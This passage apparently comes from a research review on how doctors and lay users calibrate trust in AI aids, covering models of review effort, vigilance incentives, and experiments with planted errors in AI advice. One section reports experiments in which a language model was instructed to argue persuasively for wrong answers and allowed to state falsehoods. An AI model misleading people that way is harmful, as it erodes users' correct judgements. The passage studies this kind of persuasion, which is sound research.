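A second reader provides faster feedback, but it is still selective. Suppose the doctor biopsies every patient whom either she or the better machine flags. She does 35 biopsies per 100 patients, and the machine is right in about 25 of them and wrong in 10. The odds in its favour still fall, because she now verifies all nine of its false alarms but only 16 of its 81 correct all-clears. To remove the bias, a hospital would have to follow up a random sample of the patients whom both readers cleared, and weight each one to represent those it did not follow up.

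### How wrong beliefs change the work

A wrong belief about an AI affects how carefully people check its work, whatever the source of that belief. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) study how the joint results of a worker and an AI change when the AI improves but the worker's belief about it is wrong.

In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, C. Each case takes a set-up time, t0, after which the AI produces an answer and the worker spends time t reviewing it. She has to choose t without knowing whether the answer is right. The AI's scale, s, is the logarithm of its size or computing power, and its accuracy is 1 − e^(−αs). The scaling factor, α, measures how much a larger model helps with this particular kind of case. If the AI is wrong, the worker corrects it with probability 1 − e^(−t). A case fails only if both of them fail, so the expected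 number of successful cases is

R = (1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t0).

A longer review makes each case more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer cases. One more minute on a case raises its chance of success by e^(−αs − t). If she spends that minute on other cases, it produces (1 − e^(−αs − t)) / (t + t0) successes on average. The best review time makes the two equal, which gives

t + t0 + 1 = e^(αs + t).

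As the AI improves, the best checking time t shrinks. It reaches zero when the AI's accuracy is t0 / (1 + t0). Beyond that point, the worker gains more by starting another case than by checking the current one.

Qi and Wang assume that the worker knows s, because she can see the version or the price, but has a mistaken value, α̂, for α. She chooses her review time using α̂, but the results depend on the true α. Such mistakes are easy to make. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people tend to judge what an AI can do by what humans find easy or hard. Qi and Wang expect the mistakes to last, partly because of verification bias and partly because new models can arrive faster than workers learn about the old ones.

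The table applies their equations to an invented worker who works eight hours a day and spends four minutes setting up each case. She catches 63% of the AI's errors with one minute of review and 86% with two. If she overestimates the AI, α̂ is twice α, so she believes an AI that is 55% accurate is 80% accurate. If she underestimates it, α̂ is half of α, so she believes an AI that is 80% accurate is 55% accurate.

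| True accuracy of the AI | Successful cases per day, accurate belief | Successful cases per day, overestimates the AI | Successful cases per day, underestimates the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 30% | 74 | 72 | 73 |
| 55% | 80 | 67 | 79 |
| 80% | 96 | 96 | 89 |
| 90% | 108 | 108 | 99 |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 30% to 55%, the worker who overestimates it gets five fewer cases right, and does slightly worse than she would with no AI. She cuts her effort by more than the improvement justifies, reviewing each answer for about a second when she should take a minute. She gets through about 120 cases instead of 96, but only 56% of them succeed instead of 83%. Qi and Wang prove that such a fall always occurs somewhere if α̂ exceeds α by a large enough factor, which depends on t0.

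A worker who underestimates the AI always gains when it improves, though more slowly than a worker with accurate beliefs. She reviews for too long and handles too few cases. As the AI improves, it gets more answers right and she shortens her reviews, both of which help her.

The last two rows of the table show a limit to this asymmetry. Once the AI's accuracy reaches 80%, a worker who overestimates it loses nothing, since even a worker with accurate beliefs would no longer check its answers. A worker who underestimates it loses seven cases a day at 80% accuracy and nine at 90%.

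Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people adjust their effort in this way. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they doubted the AI. The worker in Qi and Wang's model can be wrong only about the AI, but a doctor might know the AI's accuracy exactly and still override it too often because she overrates herself. Qi and Wang's examples of people overestimating AI come mostly from outside medicine, and include software developers who thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down (see "Software developers and weather forecasters").

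### Why vigilance costs more as errors become rarer

Even a worker who knows exactly how accurate the AI is may stop checking it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose checking an answer costs a worker $1 worth of effort and always reveals an error, and her employer pays a bonus for every correct final answer. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $100. The employer pays this bonus in nearly every case, because nearly every answer is right whether or not the worker checks.

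Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally, in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the cost of keeping people vigilant grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. A more elaborate bonus scheme can slow this growth but not stop it. They propose planting errors for workers to catch. If one case in 20 contains a planted error and the worker earns $20 for each one she catches, checking earns her an average of $1 per case however accurate the AI is. A hospital that did this would have to make sure that no planted error affected a patient's care.

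According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer who cannot afford vigilance might delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Accepting the failures is sometimes reasonable, because their number falls as the AI improves. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and each check costs $1, catching one error costs about $1,000, which is worth paying to catch a missed cancer but not a misspelt name. But even a worthwhile check can be skipped, because the doctor makes the effort and the patient gets the benefit.

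Hospitals do not usually pay doctors a bonus for each correct diagnosis, but legal liability can have a similar effect. Suppose a check takes $5 worth of a radiologist's time and a missed cancer would cost her $10,000 in damages. She then has reason to check until the AI's error rate falls below one in 2,000. If only one missed cancer in ten leads to a claim, that threshold rises to one in 200. Liability therefore keeps doctors checking for longer, but it has the same weakness as the bonus. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) considers a manufacturer and a user who share liability, where the manufacturer chooses how accurate to make the AI. Holding only the doctor liable would give her more reason to check and the manufacturer less reason to improve the product.

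Doctors also have motives that these models leave out, such as professional pride and concern for their patients. Wharton asserts that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but the theory assumes this without testing it.

Less checking may also erode the skill that checking requires. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a professional who gains skill by working through the AI's failures and loses it whenever she accepts an answer passively. Suppose working through one failure restores as much skill as one passive case removes. To keep her skill, she must then engage fully with 91% of cases if the AI fails 10% of the time, and with 99% if it fails 1% of the time. These shares assume that she learns nothing from checking a correct answer. If that teaches her half as much as a failure, the required shares fall to 65% and 66%, so they hardly depend on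 how reliable the AI is.

### Whether underestimating the AI is the safer mistake in medicine

Qi and Wang's results suggest that underestimating an AI is safer than overestimating it, but their model assumes that a worker's review can correct wrong answers and never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In medicine, underreliance often does replace right answers with wrong ones, as when a radiologist dismisses a tumour that an AI has flagged. A physician who ignores her AI aid completely also gains nothing when it improves. If she diagnoses 80 of every 100 patients correctly on her own, she will still diagnose only 80 correctly after the aid improves from 70 correct diagnoses to 98.

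The model also leaves out two harms. One is to patients whom the worker has no time to see. When the AI is right 80% of the time, the worker in the table who underestimates it handles 96 cases a day instead of 120. In a clinic with a waiting list, 24 patients a day would be diagnosed later.

The model also leaves out the harm from wrong answers, treating them as no worse than cases the worker never started. In the same row of the table, the worker with accurate beliefs gets 24 cases a day wrong, and the one who underestimates the AI gets seven wrong. If each wrong diagnosis does as much harm as a correct one does good, the net totals are 72 and 82, so the worker who underestimates the AI does better. A worker who took this harm into account would keep checking until the AI reached 90% accuracy. If a wrong diagnosis did nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, she would keep checking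 until it reached 98%. Overestimating the AI is therefore dangerous over a wider range of AI accuracy in medicine than in the original model. Qi and Wang similarly find that a firm that pays for the AI on every case wants more checking than its workers would choose, so it can profit when they mildly underestimate the AI.

Suppose again that the physician, working alone, is right for 80 of every 100 patients, and that her errors and the AI's are unrelated. If she always accepts the AI's advice, she will err in cases where only she was right, and if she never accepts it, she will err in cases where only the AI was right. As the AI improves, the first kind of case becomes rarer and the second more common.

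| Accuracy of the AI | Cases lost per 100 by always accepting | Cases lost per 100 by never accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 14 |
| 80% | 16 | 16 |
| 90% | 8 | 18 |
| 98% | 1.6 | 19.6 |

Overreliance causes more errors while the AI is less accurate than the physician, and underreliance causes more once the AI is more accurate. At 98% AI accuracy, the two would do equal harm only if the average error from accepting bad advice were about 12 times as harmful as the average error from rejecting good advice. If the AI and the physician tend to fail on the same patients, both error counts fall by the same number of cases, which makes the ratio of underreliance errors to overreliance errors even larger at the higher accuracies.

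Part of Qi and Wang's asymmetry still holds. Trusting an AI too much can make a doctor perform worse than she would without it, while ignoring it leaves her no worse than before. Their result that underestimating the AI only slows the gain also holds if the doctor checks the AI too carefully. But it fails if she rejects the AI's correct advice, because the gap between her patients' outcomes and what the AI could have achieved then grows with every improvement in the AI.

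Nor is it true that one mistake leads to missed disease and the other only to unnecessary tests, because this depends on what the AI advised:

| The AI's advice | Accepting it when it is wrong | Rejecting it when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Disease is present | Unnecessary tests or treatment | Missed disease |
| No disease | Missed disease | Unnecessary tests or treatment |

A doctor who dismisses the AI's alerts as false alarms but feels reassured when it raises none can miss disease both when the AI flags it and when it doesn't. A single measure of her trust in the AI would not reveal this, because her distrust of the alerts and her trust in the all-clears could average out to a level that looks about right.

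## Laboratory experiments on how people revise beliefs about AI accuracy

In a laboratory, researchers can set exactly how often an AI is right, change that rate when they choose, and ask people after every answer how accurate they think the AI is. They can then compare those beliefs with what an ideal observer would conclude from the same evidence.

Most participants in these experiments are students or online workers who use an unfamiliar AI for only minutes. They have no professional training in the task, and their mistakes do not harm patients. Because they have not spent long using an earlier version of the AI, their beliefs should change faster than those of a doctor who has used an AI aid for a year. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the mistakes people make than of how long professionals take to correct them.

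### Beliefs that move half as far as they should

In the experiment that measured the strength of people's priors, Biswas and colleagues also recorded how beliefs changed from case to case. The 240 participants, all US adults, used one simulated AI assistant for three tasks. It was right in 30% of cases when it looked for grammatical errors, 60% when it planned a day's travel and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. Participants did not know these figures. They worked through ten cases of each task, and the order of the tasks varied between participants. In each case, they either let the AI answer or answered themselves, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the AI would be right next time.

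On average, beliefs moved in the right direction but only 52% as far as the Beta-Bernoulli rule prescribed. Other ways of handling unusable replies gave figures between 47% and 49%.

Whether the emergency physician uses her aid could depend on whether she revises her belief about its accuracy as much as the rule prescribes or only half as much. With a prior strength of 10, the rule raised her belief from 0.70 to 0.83 after the new version's first 20 cases. Half that revision would raise it to only 0.77. Because she is right for 80% of patients on her own, she would still prefer her own judgement, even though the aid is now right for 90%.

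Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to rate it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, or about 4 in a simpler statistical model. Once Biswas and colleagues accounted for those earlier ratings, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Someone who has watched the assistant fail at grammar has some reason to expect little of it when it first plans a trip. But in this experiment, the assistant was worst at grammar and best at pictures, so a general impression was a poor guide. The same could happen in a hospital that uses one language model for many jobs. If a radiologist rates the model 30 points lower because it writes bad letters, she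 might initially rate its reading of scans about 10 points lower.

Distrust can also spread to other products. In a 2024 study cited by Biswas and colleagues, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter found that people were less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one had performed badly.

Before participants had seen any evidence of the AI's accuracy, their estimates of it were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less often when they were confident in themselves.

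### Why an unmoved report can hide learning

Biswas and colleagues later reanalysed the same 7,200 trials. The participant's reported belief did not change in 67.3% of them, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%. When they analysed only the reports that changed, the estimated update rose from about half of the full Bayesian step to 0.949 of it.

Rounding could produce a similar pattern to ignoring two cases in three and learning almost perfectly from the rest. Suppose a participant follows the Beta-Bernoulli rule exactly, starts at 70% with a prior strength of 10, and rounds her answers to the nearest 10%. She then sees the AI give nine correct answers in a row. Her belief rises after each one and ends at 84%, but her reported belief changes only once, from 70% to 80%, so she appears to have ignored eight of the nine cases.

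The one report that changes is also misleading, because it jumps by 10 points when her belief has risen by only about 2. An analyst who looked only at changed reports would think she had overreacted, so the figure of 0.949 does not show that people update almost perfectly when they update at all.

Participants may also leave a slider where it is because they are tired, or because a small change does not seem worth reporting. But some may have learned nothing. The people whose reports never moved in 30 cases saw feedback that was just as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by about 30 points at both the start and the end, while the other participants reduced their average error from about 31 points to 21. Researchers cannot tell from the reports alone whether the first group learned nothing or learned something without reporting it. Their decisions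 about when to let the AI answer might help settle this, but Biswas and colleagues did not model beliefs and decisions together.

This problem is worse in surveys of professionals, because many of them use five-point scales. A doctor could raise her estimate of an AI's accuracy from 70% to 80% and tick "somewhat reliable" both times.

### Advice from an AI that is always wrong

Participants in that experiment learned the correct answer in every case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what happens when they do not. People first answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

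In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did not. In both experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive outcome feedback or not, and some saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. The table gives the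 share of students the AI persuaded in conversation on the last question.

| Last question | Outcome feedback | AI always right before | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

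When participants received no feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference to its influence. In the third experiment, the always-wrong AI persuaded more people than the always-right one, though chance could explain the gap. When participants did receive feedback, four errors in a row sharply reduced the AI's influence.

The 61% in the first row overstates how gullible the students were. Their average confidence in their original answers was only 21%, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The AI was also arguing for the right answer on the last question in about half of the cases. Still, the students who had watched the AI fail four times relied on it more than their stated trust would suggest. Most followed its advice on the last question, but in a survey afterwards they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average.

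Confident people were harder to persuade. Without feedback, the AI persuaded 89% of the students who were unsure and 44% of those who were confident and correct. When Jones and colleagues combined the experiments, true and false claims were about equally persuasive to people with 50% confidence in their answers, but at 90% confidence, true claims succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than false ones. Confidence was still a poor guide to who was right, because 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, so this share would probably be lower for doctors in their own specialty.

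Even when students resisted a false claim, they did not seem to trust the AI less afterward. On the first four questions of the third experiment, students without feedback who disagreed with the AI accepted 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones. Yet those who had heard only false claims were just as easy to persuade on the last question. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to decide that the AI was unreliable. If doctors do the same, they could correct an AI's errors for weeks without lowering their opinion of it. Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs a direct test.

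In the third experiment, the AI persuaded 42% of students in conversation but only 17% with a hint that stated an answer without reasons. With feedback, a perfect record raised the persuasion rate for hints from 6% to 25%. An on-screen alert resembles a hint more closely, while a chatbot that explains its diagnosis is closer to a conversation. If a hospital replaces alerts with such a chatbot, doctors may accept more advice even if its accuracy stays the same.

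People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but the AI persuaded them just as often as it persuaded others. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The result on expertise is weak evidence about professionals, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced".

The persuasion rates are probably higher than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to state falsehoods, and did not pay participants for correct answers. The comparison between people with and without feedback is more useful, because its result held for both easy and difficult targets of persuasion. That result also agrees with the theory of selective feedback.

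### Whether trust falls faster than it recovers

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Biswas and colleagues describe this work as showing that a few visible errors lowered trust more than Bayesian updating would justify.

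Those experiments show that people lose trust easily, but not how they regain it. To study recovery, researchers have to make an AI worse and then better again. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) did this with a betting game of 60 questions. For each question, participants saw an AI's answer and how confident it was. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

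The AI normally showed more confidence when it was right. For one group, it gave five wrong answers with high confidence after the first ten questions, then returned to normal for the last 45. A control group saw no such errors. The average bet was 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw the errors. After the errors, that group also earned less per question, 4.0 cents compared with 5.2 cents in the control group.

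Five misleading answers therefore lowered trust, and the 45 normal answers that followed did not restore it. Some caution was sensible at first, because 5 of the first 15 answers had been misleading. By the end of the game, only 5 of 60 had been, so the caution should have faded.

A further test, which varied the number of confident errors, suggests that people relearned how to judge the AI but remained nervous about it. In the last 20 questions, people who had seen five confident errors judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had seen none (92%). But they bet less, averaging 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. One confident error had no clear effect on bets, and nine did not lower them more than five did.

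People lowered their bets less when the AI gave five right answers with low confidence than when it gave wrong answers with high confidence. Confident errors in one subject, either mathematics or trivia, also lowered bets in the other. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in the subject where the AI had made the errors and by 0.53 cents in the other.

An experiment that lasted several days gave a more hopeful result. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), 201 people searched a website for houses that met a list of requirements. They did this in three sessions, two days apart, and could ask an AI for a suggestion. In each session, the AI's suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Participants were split into eight groups to cover every possible order of correct and wrong sessions, and they filled in a trust questionnaire after each session.

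In an experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, trust fell significantly whenever the AI was right in one session and wrong in the next. But when the AI was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, trust rose after the second session and again after the third. The researchers had expected trust not to recover. They suggest that people may forgive early errors if the system seems to be learning.

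When the AI had only one good session, average trust over the week was higher if that session came first than if it came last. With two good sessions, the order made no significant difference, though each group had only about 25 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Biswas and colleagues also cite work by Kahr and colleagues in which both an AI's accuracy and people's earlier experiences with it strongly affected how much they relied on it.

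First impressions may affect professionals differently from novices. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) note in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* that knowledge of a subject can affect both users' trust in a system and their confidence in spotting its errors. A dermatologist who sees an AI misread a mole on its first day recognizes the mistake, while a student might accept the answer and form a good impression of the AI.

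The house hunters' behaviour changed faster than their trust. In the group whose AI was wrong in the first two sessions, at most 12% of those who looked at a suggestion in those sessions submitted it. In the third session, when the AI was right, about 70% did. They could adjust this quickly because they could open the suggested house and check it against the list. In the group whose AI was always wrong, the share who looked at its suggestions fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last, so most of them would not have found out if the AI had then improved.

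Ease of checking may explain why the house hunters regained trust and the gamblers did not. Anyone could see whether a house had a supermarket nearby. In the betting game, people had only the AI's own confidence to go on before they placed a bet, and they had learned from its errors that this confidence could mislead them. The two experiments also measured different things, one through a questionnaire and the other through bets with money. The gamblers had only minutes to recover, while the house hunters had days between sessions.

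Two other experiments support the idea that trust falls more easily than it rises. Biswas and colleagues found in their reanalysis that people were somewhat less likely to change their reported belief after a correct answer than after an equally surprising error. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 263 people took advice from either GPT-5 or another person. The first time people disagreed with their advisor, before the advisor had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of them and human advisors persuaded 50%. After four correct answers in a row, GPT-5 persuaded 90%, which was not significantly higher. When it had been right only half the time, it persuaded 55%.

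This asymmetry is partly arithmetic, because a rate that starts at 83% can rise by at most 17 points but fall by as many as 83. It may also partly reflect good reasoning, since even a careful observer can notice a collapse in accuracy sooner than an improvement.

On balance, trust fell faster than it recovered in these experiments. The house hunters were the clearest exception. None of the experiments tested someone like the emergency physician, who has had good reason to distrust an aid for months before it becomes much better. The house hunters came closest, but they had seen at most four bad suggestions.

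### When a more accurate model makes a team worse

An update can also move errors from one kind of case to another. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

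As a hypothetical example, suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, 400 of them elderly. The old version of the AI makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. She checks every prediction for a younger patient and corrects all 50. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all of them are on elderly patients, whose predictions she doesn't check. After the update, she relies too much on the AI for elderly patients, so 20 errors get through where none did before. She relies too little on it for younger patients, because she still checks their 600 predictions even though all of them are now correct.

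Bansal and colleagues tested this effect in an online game. Workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. If they accepted Marvin's advice, they gained 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would break even. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

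After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a new version that made no errors on objects the old one had judged correctly, and these workers' scores improved. Others got a version that made errors where the old one had been right. They scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn again when to trust Marvin.

This relearning can be expensive in the game. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and the old Marvin is wrong about all of them and right about everything else. A worker who has learned this accepts its advice on the other 80 objects and earns $3.20. Both updates in the table are 85% accurate.

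| Version of Marvin | Where it is wrong | Earnings per 100 objects with old habits | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 blue squares | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Update with no new errors | 15 of the blue squares | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Update with new errors | 15 objects that are not blue squares | $0.20 | $3.40 |

With the second update, the worker loses $3.00 per 100 objects until she relearns when to trust Marvin, and then gains $0.20 per 100 over the old version. She therefore needs 15 objects after relearning to make up for each object she checked before relearning. If a clinician faced the same payoffs and checked 520 to 780 cases between updates, she would have to relearn within about 33 to 49 cases to benefit before the next update. Payoffs in medicine vary widely, and an update that improved accuracy more would give her more time to relearn.

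Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits users' experience with a compatibility score. This is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

The first update in the table scores 80/80, or 1, and the second scores 65/80, or 0.81. An overall accuracy figure would not distinguish them.

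Real models often have much lower compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict criminal reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data were better in every comparison, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. This is an extreme increase in training data, so the scores may not be typical of commercial updates. Newer large language models can also do worse than older ones on some cases, as o1-preview did on a few of the journal cases in the study by Brodeur and colleagues.

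An update with a low compatibility score does not harm every user equally. New errors harm a doctor's decisions only when they fall on cases where she has stopped checking the AI's advice. If she trusted the old version only for elderly patients, she would catch new errors on younger ones. A developer with thousands of users cannot track when each of them trusts the AI, so the compatibility score counts every new error.

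Developers can raise the compatibility score by penalizing the new model during training for each error on a case that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Beyond that point, each gain in compatibility required a larger loss of accuracy, because avoiding new errors meant losing some of the new model's improvements.

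## Experiments with doctors and nurses

Unlike the gamblers and house hunters in the laboratory, doctors and nurses have specialist knowledge that should help them recognise bad AI advice before they act on it. Researchers test this mostly with vignettes, short written cases with a known answer, and count how often clinicians accept wrong advice and reject correct advice.

### Twenty-one recommendations in a row

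In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 registered nurses and nine physicians 21 vignettes each. GPT-4 had drafted the vignettes from a medical textbook, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation, and the researchers made sure that 11 of the 21 recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was correct. They gained 10 points for accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost 10 otherwise.

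All participants first received four correct recommendations and then two wrong ones. Half worked through one series of patients and half through another, and the order of correct and wrong advice differed between the two series after the eighth vignette. After the first four cases, the AI got 11 of the remaining 17 wrong. An observer who followed the Beta-Bernoulli rule, with a prior belief of 70% and a prior strength of 10, would have estimated the AI's accuracy at 79% after the first four cases and 55% after the last.

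Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16.5%. Of the advice they accepted, 40% was wrong. The first error came right after the four correct recommendations, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. The average participant's choices were still worth about 67 points out of a possible 210, much better than accepting everything, which would have lost 10 points, or rejecting everything, which would have gained 10.

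They also said they trusted the wrong advice less, rating it about 0.8 points lower than correct advice on a seven-point scale. Each trust score was the average of three answers, about how much participants trusted the recommendation, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. Since participants gave these ratings before they learned the answer, something about the wrong advice must have made them doubt it. Choudhury and colleagues warn that people may still follow advice they trust less.

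The gap between trust and action may be smaller than it seems. In the researchers' statistical model, a nurse with up to ten years' experience, judging an easier case halfway through the experiment, would rate a correct recommendation at about 4.8 and a wrong one at about 4.0. The middle of the scale is 4, so accepting about half of the wrong recommendations is roughly what one would expect from people with no strong view either way. The experiment forced them to choose, whereas in a clinic a nurse with the same doubts could repeat a measurement or ask a colleague.

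Trust did not closely track the AI's accuracy. In one series, average trust rose from 5.0 to 5.4 over the first four vignettes, then dropped to 3.6 on the fifth, before participants knew that the AI's recommendation was wrong. The drop must therefore have come from the case or the content of the recommendation. Over all 21 vignettes, trust fell by about 1.1 points in this series and hardly at all in the other, although the AI was right equally often in both.

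Feedback also did not clearly make participants better at judging the recommendations. The difference in trust between correct and wrong recommendations did not reliably grow as they went on. This difference was larger among clinicians with more than ten years' experience, which suggests that they recognised errors better, but the analysis was exploratory and the sample small. Participants who gave one recommendation a high score also tended to score the next one highly. They may have carried over an impression of the AI, as Biswas and colleagues' participants did between tasks, or some people may give higher ratings than others.

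The researchers fixed which vignettes had wrong advice and where they came in the series, so a low rating could reflect a confusing case rather than bad advice. Nurses do not usually make the diagnoses that the task required, and an online panel company recruited the participants without any check on their licences. One series had a 45-second limit, and Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missed decisions as rejections. Excluding them raises the share of wrong advice accepted slightly, to 51.7%, and lowers the share of correct advice rejected to 13.2%.

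No hospital would knowingly use an AI that is wrong more often than it is right. But the two rates can show what would happen if clinicians took the same habits to a better system:

| Accuracy of the AI | Wrong advice accepted, per 100 cases | Correct advice rejected, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (as in the experiment) | 26.2 | 7.8 |
| 75% | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| 98% | 1.0 | 16.1 |

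Overreliance on the AI in the experiment was more than three times as common as underreliance. If the AI were 90% accurate and the clinicians behaved the same way, the proportions would reverse, and the clinicians would make fewer mistakes by accepting all of its advice. This calculation assumes that a better AI's errors are as easy to recognise as those planted in the experiment. If they are harder to recognise, clinicians would accept more than half of them.

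### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians were given the original recommendations, and the other half were given a version in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

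*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse through the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The altered advice proposed ALS, a different and usually fatal disease, and cited a test of her muscles' electrical activity. The physicians had received no such test result, so a careful reader could discover the mistake.

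Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The errors also reduced the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received the same advice. If the errors affected scores only in the cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points on average. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. If the errors didn't affect the physicians who never consulted it, those who did lost about 40 points on each case with an error.

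Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so, as Bihorac points out, the trial can't show how much the course helped. There was also no group without AI. The trial therefore shows that physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether those whose advice was wrong half the time did worse than they would have without it.

A larger American study from 2023 did include that comparison. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure, first without AI and then with it. Ordinary AI predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Clinicians who could not tell biased predictions from ordinary ones would therefore become more accurate on average only if fewer than about one prediction in five were biased. The researchers also showed some clinicians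 which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used, but this did little to reduce the harm from biased predictions.

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A lower score does not by itself prove automation bias, because a physician may examine the advice carefully and still be misled, just as a colleague's mistaken letter or a mislabelled lab result could mislead her. To find out whether physicians defer to machines in particular, researchers would have to give another group the same errors from a human source.

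In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse under either label, even among radiologists, who rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI.

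This evidence supports the reply, which matters most when choosing a remedy. A course on the weaknesses of AI might be enough if physicians deferred to machines in particular, but if any plausible wrong statement misleads them, they need an independent reason to doubt it, such as a second opinion that does not depend on the first. A 2026 trial tested another remedy, cues about the AI's accuracy (see "Methods tested for keeping trust in line with reliability").

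A more recent randomized study of labels tested internal medicine faculty, who specialize in adult medicine. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October, they rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was AI or human.

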